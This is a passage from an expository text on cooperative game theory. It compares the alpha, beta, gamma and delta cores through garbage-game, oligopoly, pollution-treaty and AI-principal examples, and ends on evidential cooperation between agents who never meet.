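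When three players have one bag each, an agreement is therefore stable if nobody gets more than two bags and at most one player gets more than one. If the amounts differ, even the agreement that everyone keeps their own garbage may fail. In Abe's example, players 1, 2 and 3 own 3, 12 and 15 units. Players 2 and 3 could leave together and face at most 3 units each, so they would not agree to keep 12 and 15.

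The players could, however, agree to dump everything on player 1, who passes his own 3 units to player 2. Player 1 then has 27 units, but he could end up with the same 27 if he left the agreement alone. Abe proves that an agreement to dump everything on the player with the least garbage, who has the least to retaliate with, is always stable.

Two agreements can also give the same payoffs but depend on threats to different degrees. If three players with one bag each keep their own, each bears 1, but any of them would gain by dumping on a neighbour unless the others retaliated. If each instead dumps on the next player in a circle, each still bears 1, but this agreement is a strong equilibrium even in a single round, so it needs no threats.

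### One action that punishes everybody

Alpha and beta agree for a coalition S if the outsiders have one joint strategy that is worst for every member, whatever the coalition does. Call this strategy d*. In symbols, for every member i, every strategy c of the coalition and every strategy d of the outsiders,

Fᵢ(c, d*) ≤ Fᵢ(c, d).

The proof is the earlier argument about an outsider who can cut the power to everything a coalition builds. If a reply gives every member enough against d*, it gives them at least as much against any other d, so it also works as a guarantee.

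Hirai (2016), in *Single-payoff farsighted stable sets in strategic games with dominant punishment strategies*, credits the condition to Nakayama (1998) and states it for individual players. A player's dominant punishment strategy minimizes every other player's payoff, whatever the others do. If every outsider has such a strategy, the outsiders can use them together as d*.

In the garbage game with three players, the condition holds against a player who leaves alone, since the other two can both dump on that player. It does not hold against a pair such as players 1 and 2, because player 3 hurts player 1 most by dumping in player 1's yard and hurts player 2 most by dumping in player 2's.

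Alpha and beta still agree for the pair because dumping both bags on player 3 is the best strategy for both members whatever player 3 does, so knowing player 3's choice would not change what they do. Yu and Nakayama (2011), in *A Note on the α- and β-Cores in TU Coalitional Strategic Games*, call such a strategy coalitionally dominant. A dominant punishment is therefore enough to make the definitions agree, but is not necessary.

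In Aumann's matrix, player 3 has no column that is worst for both members, and the pair has no row that is best for both, since row 1 always favours player 1 and row 2 always favours player 2. Members in the garbage game fear different moves by the outsiders but agree on their own best move. The pair in Aumann's matrix disagrees on that too, so it helps them to know what player 3 will do.

### Scarf's theorem

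Without side payments, fairly general conditions ensure that at least one agreement is stable in the alpha sense. Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution for a General Class*, proved that the alpha-core is non-empty if the following conditions hold:

- Each player's set of strategies is compact and convex. For a single quantity, such as spending, this means a range that includes its end points and everything between them.
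- Each player's payoff is continuous, so that a small change in anyone's action never makes it jump.
- Each player's payoff is quasi-concave in the actions of all players together.

Quasi-concavity means that if two joint plans each give a player at least a certain payoff, any blend of the plans does too. A blend moves every player's action the same fraction of the way from one plan to the other. If a company spends $2 million under one plan and $4 million under the other, it spends $3 million under the blend halfway between them.

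The garbage game meets these conditions if the players can divide their garbage, because each player's loss is the total amount of garbage dumped in that player's yard. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis extend the theorem to players whose preferences can't be described by a payoff function.

Scarf's proof relies on balanced collections of coalitions. In a balanced collection, every coalition has a positive weight, and the weights of each player's coalitions add up to 1. With three players, the three pairs form a balanced collection if each has weight 1/2, as though each player spent half the time in each of two pairs. A game is balanced if all the players together can secure a list x whenever every coalition in a balanced collection can secure x for its members.

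Scarf showed in 1967 that every balanced game has a non-empty core. One way to prove this is to look at the lists that some coalition can only just secure and no coalition can beat. These lists form a surface, and each coalition covers the part it can only just secure. Topological covering theorems give conditions under which such parts must overlap. Here they imply that at some point x on the surface, the coalitions that can only just secure x include a balanced collection. The whole group can then secure x too, and no coalition can beat it, so x is in the core. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) gives a new derivation of Scarf's result from a topological covering theorem.

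It remains to show that Scarf's conditions make the game balanced under alpha. The three pairs show how this works. Suppose that

- players 1 and 2 can guarantee x₁ and x₂ by playing p₁ and p₂,
- players 1 and 3 can guarantee x₁ and x₃ by playing q₁ and q₃, and
- players 2 and 3 can guarantee x₂ and x₃ by playing r₂ and r₃.

Now let each player choose the point halfway between their two actions. Player 1 plays (p₁ + q₁)/2, player 2 plays (p₂ + r₂)/2 and player 3 plays (q₃ + r₃)/2. This joint plan is also halfway between

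(p₁, p₂, r₃) and (q₁, r₂, q₃).

Player 1 gets at least x₁ from the first of these, because p₁ and p₂ guarantee it whatever player 3 does. Player 1 also gets at least x₁ from the second, because q₁ and q₃ guarantee it whatever player 2 does. By quasi-concavity, player 1 gets at least x₁ from the halfway plan. The same reasoning works for players 2 and 3, so the three together can secure x. *The existence of TU a-core in normal form games* (Zhao, 1999) writes out this averaging for any balanced collection.

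The theorem shows only that a stable agreement exists, and that agreement may be a poor one for some players. *An Economic Approach to Social Choice II* (Bergstrom and Rader, 1978) describes two people who each enjoy an activity that bothers the other. If they do amounts y₁ and y₂, each between 0 and 3, their payoffs are y₁ − y₂²/2 and y₂ − y₁²/2. Each can guarantee only −1.5, because the other might do the full 3. The alpha-core therefore contains the agreement y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 2, which gives the first person −1.5, although both would get 0 if neither did anything.

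The result also depends on letting outsiders respond with any of their strategies. If traders can respond to a departure only with goods they have, the alpha-core may be empty. *An Exchange Economy Can Have an Empty Alpha-Core* (Holly, 1994) shows this with three traders whose utilities are linear.

### Why the beta-core may be empty

The averaging argument doesn't carry over to beta. For player 1, it used the pair's actions p₁ and p₂ against player 3's action r₃. For player 2, the halfway plan has to be split differently, into

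(p₁, p₂, q₃) and (q₁, r₂, r₃),

so p₁ and p₂ also have to work against q₃. Under alpha they do, since they work against everything. Under beta, players 1 and 2 may need one reply to r₃ and a different reply to q₃, and the halfway plan has room for only one.

Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis report that Scarf also showed that beta gives coalitions so much power that games with an empty beta-core are easy to construct. A small change to the garbage game produces one. Three players can divide their garbage between yards as they like, and each has a dollar, worth 1, that they can keep or hand over in whole or in part. Handing over money is an action in the game, like dumping garbage. A player's payoff is the money received, minus the money given away and the garbage in the player's yard.

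All payoffs in this game are linear, so Scarf's theorem applies and the alpha-core is not empty. It contains (−1, −1, −1), for example. As in Aumann's game, players 1 and 2 do no better by fixing a transfer before they know what player 3 will do. The amounts they can count on still add up to −2, so the pair cannot guarantee both members more than −1.

The beta-core is empty. Under beta the pair knows how much garbage player 3 will dump in each yard, so the luckier member can hand over the right amount to divide the burden of one bag between them in any proportion.

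Every agreement gives some player or pair a reason to leave. Nobody will accept a cost above 2, because a player alone never has to bear more than that. The costs add up to 3, so if nobody bears more than 2, the two players who bear most bear at least 2 between them and at least 0.5 each. If they leave, they bear 1 between them and can reduce both their costs by the same percentage.

### Side payments and oligopoly

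With transferable utility, the alpha-core can be empty even if all of Scarf's conditions hold, as the garbage game shows. A game is balanced if the weighted total of what the coalitions in any balanced collection can secure is no more than what the whole group can secure. In the garbage game with three players, each pair can secure −1. Giving each pair a weight of 1/2 makes the weighted total −1.5, which is more than the −3 available to all three, so the game is not balanced and its core is empty. A disposal plant would therefore have to cut the total loss from 3 to 1.5 for a stable agreement to exist.

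Zhao proves that the alpha-core is non-empty under two stronger assumptions. Payoffs must be concave, so that a plan halfway between two others gives each player at least the average of their payoffs from those two. The game must also be weakly separable, meaning that when a coalition uses the strategy that guarantees it the highest total payoff, the outsiders' reply that minimizes that total also minimizes each member's payoff.

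The garbage game with divisible garbage satisfies the first assumption but not the second. If player 3 dumps on player 1, the total for players 1 and 2 falls to −1, the lowest player 3 can make it. But player 2 gets 0, and would get less if player 3 dumped on player 2 instead. Alpha and beta give every coalition the same total in this game, so the order of moves is not the cause. Yu and Nakayama likewise find that the beta-core can be empty even when payoffs are concave and the two definitions give equal totals.

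Zhao gives an example that does satisfy weak separability. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets 2 minus the distance between his number and player 2's, and players 2 and 3 always get 1. Alone, player 1 can guarantee 1.5 by choosing 0.5. All three together can get 4. In the alpha-core, player 3 gets 1, and players 1 and 2 can divide the remaining 3 in any way that gives player 1 at least 1.5 and player 2 at least 1.

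Under beta, player 1 sees player 2's number before choosing. If players cannot randomise, player 1 can therefore copy that number and secure a payoff of 2 on its own. The only stable division left is (2, 1, 1), and player 2 loses all bargaining power over player 1.

Oligopolies, markets in which a few firms sell the same product, satisfy weak separability automatically. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Outsiders can punish a coalition most by producing as much as they can, because the resulting low price hurts every member, whatever the coalition does. Zhao shows that the alpha-core with side payments is non-empty if each firm's profit is continuous and concave. In such markets it always equals the beta-core with side payments, according to *A β-core existence result and its application to oligopoly markets*, which Zhao published in the same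 year.

In one of Zhao's examples, two firms sell at a price of 6 minus their total output. Firm 1 can produce up to 3 units at a cost of 1 each, and firm 2 can produce up to 4 units at a cost of 2 each. If firm 2 produced all it could, the most firm 1 could earn would be 0.25, by producing half a unit. Firm 2 would also earn 0.25 if firm 1 produced all it could. Together they can earn 6.25 if firm 1 produces 2.5 units and pays firm 2 to produce nothing. Any division of the 6.25 that gives each firm at least 0.25 is in the core.

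Zhao acknowledges that such a core is large because it is based on the worst outsiders could do. But this makes it a useful test for a proposed merger. If even the alpha-core is empty, then however the merged firm's profit is divided, some group of firms can guarantee itself more by staying out. Principals can test a shared AI the same way. If a group can guarantee itself more than a proposed division gives it, more optimistic assumptions about the outsiders will not make that division stable.

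Outside oligopoly, Zhao's existence result for the beta-core requires strong separability. This condition applies the same idea when the outsiders move first, so the choice that most damages the coalition's total must also most damage each member. Utsumi, in *A β-core of Incomplete Information Games*, notes that Nakayama's condition is slightly stronger. If Nakayama's condition holds for every coalition, the alpha and beta cores coincide, so Scarf's theorem also gives a non-empty beta-core without side payments.

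### All-or-nothing choices

Some decisions about AI do not fit Scarf's conditions. Suppose a rival AI costs 2 to build and earns 3, but only once it is finished. Its owner gets 0 by not starting and 1 by finishing. Stopping halfway costs 1 and earns nothing, so the owner gets −1. Quasi-concavity, one of Scarf's conditions, rules out this kind of dip between two better options.

All-or-nothing choices can leave a group without any stable agreement. Suppose three principals can build AIs only in pairs, and each can join only one pair at a time. Their preferences run in a circle, like those of Ann, Bella and Carol. Principal 1 most wants to pair with principal 2, principal 2 with principal 3, and principal 3 with principal 1. The payoffs are also the same as in that example, except that a principal left out gets 0 instead of 1. The principals cannot make side payments.

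A pair can earn at most 5 in total, and the third principal gets nothing. Even if the principals take turns or draw lots, their payoffs cannot add up to more than 5, so under any agreement somebody gets less than 2. Suppose it is principal 2. Principal 1's best outcome is to always work with principal 2, which would give principal 1 a payoff of 3 and principal 2 a payoff of 2. Principal 1 must be getting less than 3 under the agreement, because otherwise principal 2 would already be getting 2. Both would therefore gain by pairing up permanently, and principal 3 could not stop them. The same argument works whichever principal gets less than 2, so the alpha-core and the beta-core are both empty.

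Now suppose that the principals can divide their computing power between two projects, and that the benefits of a project are proportional to the smaller of its two contributions. Each principal can put half its power into a project with each of the others and get

3/2 + 2/2 = 2.5.

This agreement is stable under both definitions. If two principals left to work only with each other, one of them would get at most 2. No other arrangement gives all three more than 2.5. Dividing the computing power helps because nobody has to be idle, whereas drawing lots always leaves one principal out.

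Stable agreements can exist even when choices are all-or-nothing. Masuzawa (2005), in *On the Computation of Cores of Games with Punishment-Dominance Relations*, describes a class of games in which the alpha-core is never empty, even if players have only a few options and payoffs are not quasi-concave. In these games, for any two actions of a player, one is at least as bad as the other for everyone else, whatever the others do. Examples include the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players and voluntary contributions to a public good. If the options are finite, each player has an action that is worst for all the others, so the alpha-core and beta-core coincide and neither is empty.

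A principal who can only contribute computing power to a shared AI or withhold it may be in such a game, if withholding it hurts all the others. The three principals who choose partners are not, because choosing one partner helps that partner and hurts the other. Masuzawa also gives an algorithm that finds an agreement in the alpha-core for finite games of this class. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of players times the largest number of options any player has. Masuzawa used the algorithm to find a stable agreement in a game with 20 players.

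## Pollution treaties, and threats that would not be carried out

Alpha and beta both allow outsiders to do whatever hurts a breakaway group most, however much it hurts them too. If a country leaves a pollution treaty, the others might pollute as much as they can, though this harms them too. If a firm leaves a cartel, the others might flood the market until the price falls to zero. By this reasoning, a cartel member should accept any share of the profit, however small, because the others could reduce its profit to zero if it left. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, call this conclusion absurd and ask why a group that leaves should expect the others to act "without regard to their own interests".

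If outsiders would not carry out such threats, the alpha and beta cores classify too many agreements as stable. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, quotes Harsanyi's view that each side in a conflict would look for a compromise between increasing the other side's losses and limiting its own.

### A treaty between three countries

A small example with side payments shows how much the assumption matters. Countries 1, 2 and 3 each choose an effort a between 0 and 3, for instance how far to cut their emissions. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, whoever makes it, and an effort of a costs the country that makes it a²/2. Country i therefore gets

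a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − aᵢ²/2.

A country acting for itself makes an effort of 1, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains. If two countries act together, each unit is worth 2 to the pair, so each country makes an effort of 2. If all three act together, each makes an effort of 3. The total effort is 9, and each country gets a benefit of 9 minus a cost of 4.5, which leaves 4.5, so the three have 13.5 to divide.

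Suppose country 1 leaves. Under alpha and beta, the other two make no effort, since this is worst for country 1 whatever it does. Country 1 then makes an effort of 1 and gets 0.5. If countries 1 and 2 leave together, country 3 makes no effort, and the pair each make an effort of 2. Each gets 4 − 2 = 2, so together they get 4.

Punishing country 1 in this way also hurts countries 2 and 3. If they make no effort, they get only 1 each. If they kept working together and made an effort of 2 each, the total effort would be 5 and they would get 3 each. They would therefore give up 4 between them to lower country 1's payoff by 4.

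### Outsiders who act alone

In the 1990s Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed a different assumption for treaties on cross-border pollution. In their model, production in each country pollutes, and the total pollution harms every country. They assume that if a group of countries leaves the treaty, the treaty collapses and each remaining country does what is best for itself, while the group does what is best for its members combined. All of them act at the same time, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which the group counts as a single player.

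The group's total in this equilibrium is what it can secure under the gamma rule. The gamma-core is the set of agreements that no group can block when each group can secure its total under this rule. Stamatopoulos (2018) reports in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games* that Chander and Tulkens showed that, under certain assumptions, a particular agreement in their model belongs to the gamma-core.

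Chander later extended the definition to strategic games in general. If there are several equilibria, he uses the one that is best for the breakaway group. Outsiders may still harm the group, but only as a side effect of pursuing their own interests. Chander calls this a refusal to cooperate, in contrast to the war that alpha and beta assume.

In the example, if country 1 leaves, all three countries make an effort of 1, and country 1 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If countries 1 and 2 leave together, each makes an effort of 2 and country 3 makes an effort of 1. Each member of the pair gets 5 − 2 = 3, so the pair's total is 6.

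When its members can make side payments, a coalition can secure at least as much under gamma as under beta. The coalition makes its best reply to the outsiders' strategy in both cases, but under beta the outsiders choose the strategy that leaves that reply worth as little as possible, while under gamma they choose a strategy for their own benefit. The gamma-core therefore lies inside the beta-core.

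### Outsiders who stay together

The names gamma and delta come from *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983). As *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) describes the model, each player names the coalition they want to join. Under the gamma rule, a coalition forms only if all its members name it. Otherwise, the players who named it end up alone. Under the delta rule, players who name the same coalition stay together even if others on their list go elsewhere. If players 1 and 2 name {1, 2, 3} and player 3 names {2, 3}, all three end up alone under gamma, but players 1 and 2 stay together under delta.

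*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) reports that Hart and Kurz argue for the gamma rule on the grounds that a coalition formed by the agreement of all its members dissolves when some of them withdraw. Neither the gamma rule nor the delta rule changes groups that have lost nobody. Abe gives an example with eight players in the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. If players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 each end up alone under gamma, while under delta players 1 and 2 stay together, as do players 5 and 6. Players 7 and 8 stay together under both rules.

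When the agreement includes everybody, gamma splits up all the outsiders and delta keeps them all together. We can then calculate what a breakaway group gets under delta by treating the outsiders as a single player who maximises their total. If country 1 leaves, countries 2 and 3 make an effort of 2 each, and country 1 makes an effort of 1 and gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. A pair that leaves gets 6 in total, as under gamma, because a single outsider cannot be split up.

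The three cores follow from these figures. The third country can get at most 9.5 if the other two need at least 4 between them, and at most 7.5 if they need at least 6.

| Rule | One country leaves | A pair leaves (total) | Stable splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | 0.5 | 4 | Every share is between 0.5 and 9.5 |
| Gamma | 2.5 | 6 | Every share is between 2.5 and 7.5 |
| Delta | 4.5 | 6 | Every share is 4.5 |

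Under delta, each country needs at least 4.5. Together the three need 13.5, the full total, so only the equal split is stable. Of all the splits that give every country at least 0, about 64% are stable under alpha and beta, and about 18% under gamma.

The rules also differ in how much the outsiders would have to want to hurt country 1. Suppose countries 2 and 3 stay together but value each unit that country 1 loses as if they had gained λ themselves. They then make an effort of 2 − λ each, and country 1 gets 4.5 − 2λ. If they don't care about hurting country 1, λ is 0 and country 1 gets 4.5, as under delta. If they care about it as much as about their own payoff, λ is 1 and country 1 gets 2.5, as under gamma. To punish country 1 as severely as alpha and beta assume, they would have to care twice as much about hurting it as about their own payoff. Harsanyi's compromise would be somewhere between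 the extremes.

Delta is not always stricter than gamma. In the example, a country that leaves does better when the others keep working together, because they make more effort. But if the outsiders worked together to compete with the breakaway group, for instance by pooling their computing power to build a better AI, the group might do worse under delta than under gamma.

### Would the outsiders split up?

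The gamma rule rules out war on those who leave, but it still assumes that the outsiders stop cooperating with one another. This may not be in their interest either. In the example, countries 2 and 3 get 3 each if they stay together after country 1 leaves, but only 2.5 each if they separate.

Ray and Vohra give one example in which the outsiders would separate and one in which they would not. In the first, three identical firms share a market. Suppose, in round numbers, that as a cartel they earn 36 in total, or 12 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, it earns 16 and they earn 16 between them. If all three compete, each earns 9. A firm that leaves would get 16 only if the other two stayed together, and they would not. With only 16 to share, at least one of them would get 8 or less and could earn 9 by leaving too. The firm that left first would therefore end up with 9,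 which is less than the 12 it had. Here the gamma rule correctly predicts what the outsiders do. Under delta no agreement would be stable, because the three firms would need 16 each, or 48 in total, and the cartel earns only 36.

In the second example, three players can provide a public good that gives each of them 1. If one leaves, the other two still provide some of the good and get 0.25 each, while the player who left gets 2 without contributing. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0, so the remaining two do better to stay together. A player who leaves can therefore count on getting 2, and no agreement can give all three that much. Ray and Vohra conclude that a group thinking of leaving has to predict how the others would regroup in the particular game.

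The treaty example resembles the public good more than the cartel, and the gap between gamma and delta grows with the number of countries. Suppose each of n countries can make an effort of up to n. An equal agreement among all n gives each country n²/2. Under gamma, if s countries leave together, each gets s²/2 + n − s, which is never more than n²/2, so the equal split is always in the gamma-core. Under delta, a country that leaves alone gets (n − 1)² + 1/2. With four countries this is 9.5, compared with 8 under the agreement, so the delta-core is empty, as it is for any larger number of countries. Stamatopoulos proves that the gamma-core is non-empty for a broad class of similar games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and the total of everyone's actions.

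Researchers who study environmental treaties have reached opposite conclusions for the same reason. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review both approaches. Studies that use the gamma-core find that a treaty including every country can be stable, because it would collapse if anyone left. Other studies assume that the remaining members carry on without the country that leaves, and typically find that only two or three countries will join a treaty. In the example, a member of a treaty between s countries gains

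(s − 1)(s − 3)/2

by leaving if the other members stay. This is 0 when s is 3, and more than 0 for any larger treaty, so no treaty with more than three members is stable, however many countries there are.

Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. The Paris Agreement did not collapse when the United States first left in 2020, which fits delta better than gamma.

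### Chander's defence of the gamma rule

Chander argues that outsiders would separate if doing so could bring everyone back to negotiations. He starts from an example that the economist Eric Maskin published in 2003. Players a, b and c can produce 24 if they all cooperate. The pairs ab, ac and bc can produce 12, 13 and 14. A player left out by the other two gets 9, and if nobody cooperates everyone gets 0.

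Suppose a and b negotiate first, and a permanently refuses to join b. They then compete for c. Player a gets 9 if b wins c, so a will offer c no more than 13 − 9 = 4. Player b can attract c by paying slightly more than 4, and keeps almost 10. If a had joined b instead, a would have had to pay 10 to b and 9 to c to bring everyone in, leaving only 5 for itself. So a stays out, and the three produce 23 instead of 24.

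This outcome occurs only if a cannot come back. If a can change its mind, c may refuse to join b, hoping that a and b will cooperate and leave c with 9. Chander therefore models the negotiations as a game that can continue indefinitely. In each round, the players say whether they will cooperate. Those who agree then decide whether to go ahead or dissolve their group. If everyone ends up alone, they all try again.

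Chander argues that if the gamma-core is non-empty, a pair does better by dissolving and waiting for the third player. Suppose the full agreement gives each player 8. Players b and c can produce only 14 without a, so at least one of them would get less than 8. If they expect the next round to end in full agreement, both do at least as well by waiting, provided that going ahead as a pair would give neither of them more than 8. Player a then gains nothing by holding out. Chander had already argued in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* that outsiders who think ahead would break up after a departure.

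However, this reasoning depends on what b and c expect a to do. If they expect a to refuse in every round, they gain nothing by dissolving their group and do better to go ahead without a. Player a then gets 9, which gives it good reason to keep refusing. Both outcomes are consistent with everyone's expectations, so the result may depend on who can convince the others that they won't give in.

### Making a costly threat credible

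Outsiders may be willing to carry out a threat that costs them something if they expect to gain from it later. In the treaty example, suppose the countries renew an equal agreement every year. If country 1 makes an effort of 1 while the others still make an effort of 3, it gets 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 that year, which is 2 more than under the treaty. If everyone then acts alone for ever, country 1 gets 2.5 a year. With δ again measuring patience, it does not gain by breaking the treaty if

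(1 − δ) × 6.5 + δ × 2.5 ≤ 4.5,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. No country has to commit itself to this punishment, because acting alone is the best that each can do when the others act alone.

A very unequal split needs a harsher threat. Suppose the agreement gives country 1 only 1 and the others 6.25 each. Country 1 could get 2.5 if the others acted in their own interest, so they have to threaten to make less effort than they would like. Making no effort for a year gives them 1 each instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating without country 1. If country 1 then returns for good, they get 6.25 a year from then on. The punishment is worth its cost to them if

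(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 6.25 ≥ 3,

so δ must be at least about 0.38. But country 1 has a reason to return only if it expects the punishment to continue, so the two sides may end up in the same kind of stand-off as in Chander's game.

Outsiders can avoid the stand-off if they can commit in advance, for example through a mediator with a published rule. No higher authority can force countries to keep such a commitment, and Grabisch and colleagues doubt that harsh punishments would be easy to apply between countries. Companies with an enforceable contract might find it easier. Alpha and beta are therefore more realistic when the outsiders can bind themselves or expect to recover their losses, and gamma and delta when they can do neither.

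In the example with three principals, principal 3's threat to destroy the rival AI would not count under the gamma rule if attacking left principal 3 even slightly worse off. The threat would count again if principal 3 committed to attacking.

The same objection applies to software agents that form teams. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) studies how designers can check in advance what such agents might do. It begins with a version of the alpha-core, then proposes another that considers only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than before the group left. This excludes threats that would hurt the outsiders themselves, but it could exclude too much in the treaty example. If country 1 leaves an equal agreement and makes an effort of 1, the other two can get at most 6 between them, compared with 9 before. Every response, even their best one, would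 therefore leave at least one of them worse off.

### Threats that outsiders could not carry out

Outsiders may be willing to carry out a threat but lack the means. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis limit each outsider to actions he could take as a member of some coalition smaller than the whole group, or to a mixture of such actions. That coalition may include members of the breakaway group.

In one example, three traders each own one unit of a good. Each trader's payoff is the amount he consumes minus the larger of the amounts the other two consume. A trader alone can consume at most 1, and a pair can share 2. Suppose the three agree on the split (0, 3/2, 3/2), which gives trader 1 a payoff of −3/2 and each of the others 0.

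If trader 1 leaves and consumes his own unit, his payoff depends on how much the others could consume. Under the loosest rule, introduced by the economist Atsushi Kajii in 1992, each outsider may threaten to consume 3, everything the three traders own. Trader 1 would get 1 − 3 = −2, so he stays. No other group can block the split either. A trader who leaves alone gets at most −2. A pair that leaves has only 2 to share and faces an outsider who consumes 3, so its members cannot both gain. The three traders cannot all gain, because traders 2 and 3 would each have to consume more than the other.

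But nobody could consume 3 after trader 1 had left with his unit. In any coalition smaller than the whole group, a trader can consume at most 2, by joining one other trader and taking everything the pair owns. If the threat is limited to 2, trader 1 gets at least 1 − 2 = −1 by leaving. This is better than −3/2, so the split is no longer stable.

In 1991 Yannelis proposed a stricter rule, which limits the outsiders to what they could do with their own resources. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis compare the rules using the split (1/2, 5/4, 5/4), which gives trader 1 a payoff of −3/4 and the others 0. Traders 1 and 2 could leave and consume 3/4 and 5/4. Under the stricter rule, trader 3 could consume at most his own unit, so leaving would raise trader 1's payoff to −1/2 and trader 2's to at least 1/4. Under the intermediate rule, trader 3 could still threaten to consume 2, and trader 2 would get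 5/4 − 2 = −3/4, so the pair would not leave.

The difference is largest for the trader with the smallest share. Suppose traders 2 and 3 consume equal amounts and trader 1 consumes no more than they do. Under Kajii's rule, a split of the three units can be stable even if trader 1 gets nothing. Under the intermediate rule he must get at least 1/3, and under the stricter rule he must get a full unit, so the only stable split is (1, 1, 1).

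The intermediate rule still allows some threats that outsiders could not carry out if the breakaway group stayed together. For trader 3 to consume 2, he would have to persuade trader 1 or trader 2 to join him and hand over a unit. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis allow this deliberately, because they have in mind a group whose members have not yet signed a binding contract, so outsiders might still lure one of them away. The rule is therefore better suited to a breakaway group that is still negotiating than to one that has already pooled its resources. It also limits only what outsiders can do, so it can allow threats they would not want to carry out.

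Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis prove that the core under their rule is non-empty if these conditions hold:

- Each player's strategies form a convex set. Each coalition's feasible joint strategies form a compact convex set that varies continuously with the agreement it might leave.
- The game is balanced. Here this means that if the coalitions in a balanced collection each have a feasible plan, and every player averages their own actions in those plans using the coalitions' weights, the result is feasible for the whole group.
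- No agreement is a blend of alternatives that some player strictly prefers to it.
- Preferences are continuous, so that a slight change to two agreements does not reverse a player's strict preference between them. A weaker form of continuity is enough if each player compares only their own actions and the feasible sets are fixed.

Kajii extended Scarf's theorem to players without payoff functions, but with a restriction that excludes many games with infinitely many possible actions. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis remove that restriction and also prove that a smaller core is non-empty.

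One application concerns players that are themselves groups and decide by vote. For example, a company might prefer one plan to another only if the chair and at least two thirds of the board do. Such a company may be unable to rank all its options consistently, because a different majority can decide each comparison. The theorem still applies if the board is finite and at least one person's approval is always necessary. If the company preferred several lotteries to the current agreement, that person would prefer each of them too. The agreement could not be a blend of those lotteries, because the blend's value to that person would be the average of the lotteries' values, which is higher than the agreement's.

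### Probabilities in place of worst cases

A group that is unsure how the others would regroup can also assign a probability to each possibility. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, define the core using a coalition's expected total. Gamma is the special case in which the coalition is certain the outsiders will separate, and delta is the case in which it is certain they will stay together.

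In the treaty example, if country 1 thinks the other two would stay together with probability p, it expects

2.5 × (1 − p) + 4.5 × p = 2.5 + 2p

from leaving. The equal split is therefore stable for any p, but the other stable splits disappear as p rises. If every country puts the probability at one half, each needs at least 3.5, and only about 5% of all splits are stable.

In the cartel, a firm that leaves expects 9 + 7p, where p is the probability that the other two stay together. An equal share of the profit is 12, so the core is non-empty only if p is at most 3/7. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a more general result for three interchangeable players who produce the most when they all cooperate and who benefit when outsiders merge. They show that a pair never gains by leaving an equal split, and that a single player doesn't either if the others are unlikely enough to stay together.

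To extend the result to larger games, they assume that a group expects less from leaving as the number of players grows. With n + 1 players, it may expect at most n/(n + 1) of what it expected with n. They argue that more outsiders would find it harder to coordinate. The condition can hold in a cartel, where an extra competitor lowers everyone's profit, but it fails in the treaty example, where a country that leaves benefits from the fourth country's added effort.

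An agreement between four countries can still be stable. Each country's equal share is 8. A country that leaves gets 9.5 if the other three stay together, 5.5 if only two of them do, and 3.5 if they all separate. Even if it is sure that at least two of the others will stay together, it does at least as well by remaining if it thinks the probability that all three will is at most 5/8. No group of two or more countries gains by leaving.

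These beliefs need not be correct. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat them as a rule of thumb for groups that cannot work out what a large number of outsiders would do. An agreement may therefore be stable only because its members underestimate how well the others would cooperate without them. It could fail once a member left and the others stayed together.

Grabisch and colleagues use probabilities to model how a treaty grows or shrinks. Countries join or leave one at a time until none wants to move or the membership repeats in a cycle. Grabisch and colleagues divide the benefits according to how much each country adds or removes when it moves, averaged over the sequences that leave every country at least as well off as it would be alone. In their example, charging a country for leaving can make a larger treaty stable. An exit fee can do the same for the treaty between countries that choose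 their effort. A member of a four-country treaty gains 1.5 by leaving if the others stay, so a fee of 1.5 would remove that gain.

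## Cooperation between agents who never meet

Outsiders can respond to a departure, let alone punish it, only if they learn about it. Some researchers have proposed a kind of cooperation between agents who will never learn anything about one another, because they live too far apart to exchange a signal.

The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts with two identical computer programs playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Neither can influence the other, but a program that cooperates has strong evidence that the other does too, since both run the same code. Under evidential decision theory, agents should take such evidence into account, so each program should cooperate. A large enough universe probably contains many civilisations that humans will never contact, and some of their members may reason much as we do but value different things. If we spend some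 of our resources on what they value, this is evidence that they are spending some of theirs on what we value, and everyone may end up better off.

The agents still have to settle how much each should do for the others. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem, although nobody bargains. An agreement is a plan for everybody that each agent works out alone and expects similar agents to work out too. A group "leaves" if its members decide to benefit only one another. Treutlein uses the core to identify the plans that no group has reason to leave.

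### Payoffs that add up

What an agent does in one part of the universe cannot help or hinder what another does in a different part. Treutlein therefore assumes that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player:

Fᵢ(a) = gᵢ₁(a₁) + gᵢ₂(a₂) + … + gᵢₙ(aₙ).

Here gᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is what player i gets from player j's action. Payoffs of this form are additively separable. This assumption excludes some values, such as caring about the average happiness of all beings in the universe, because one agent's effect on an average depends on what the others do.

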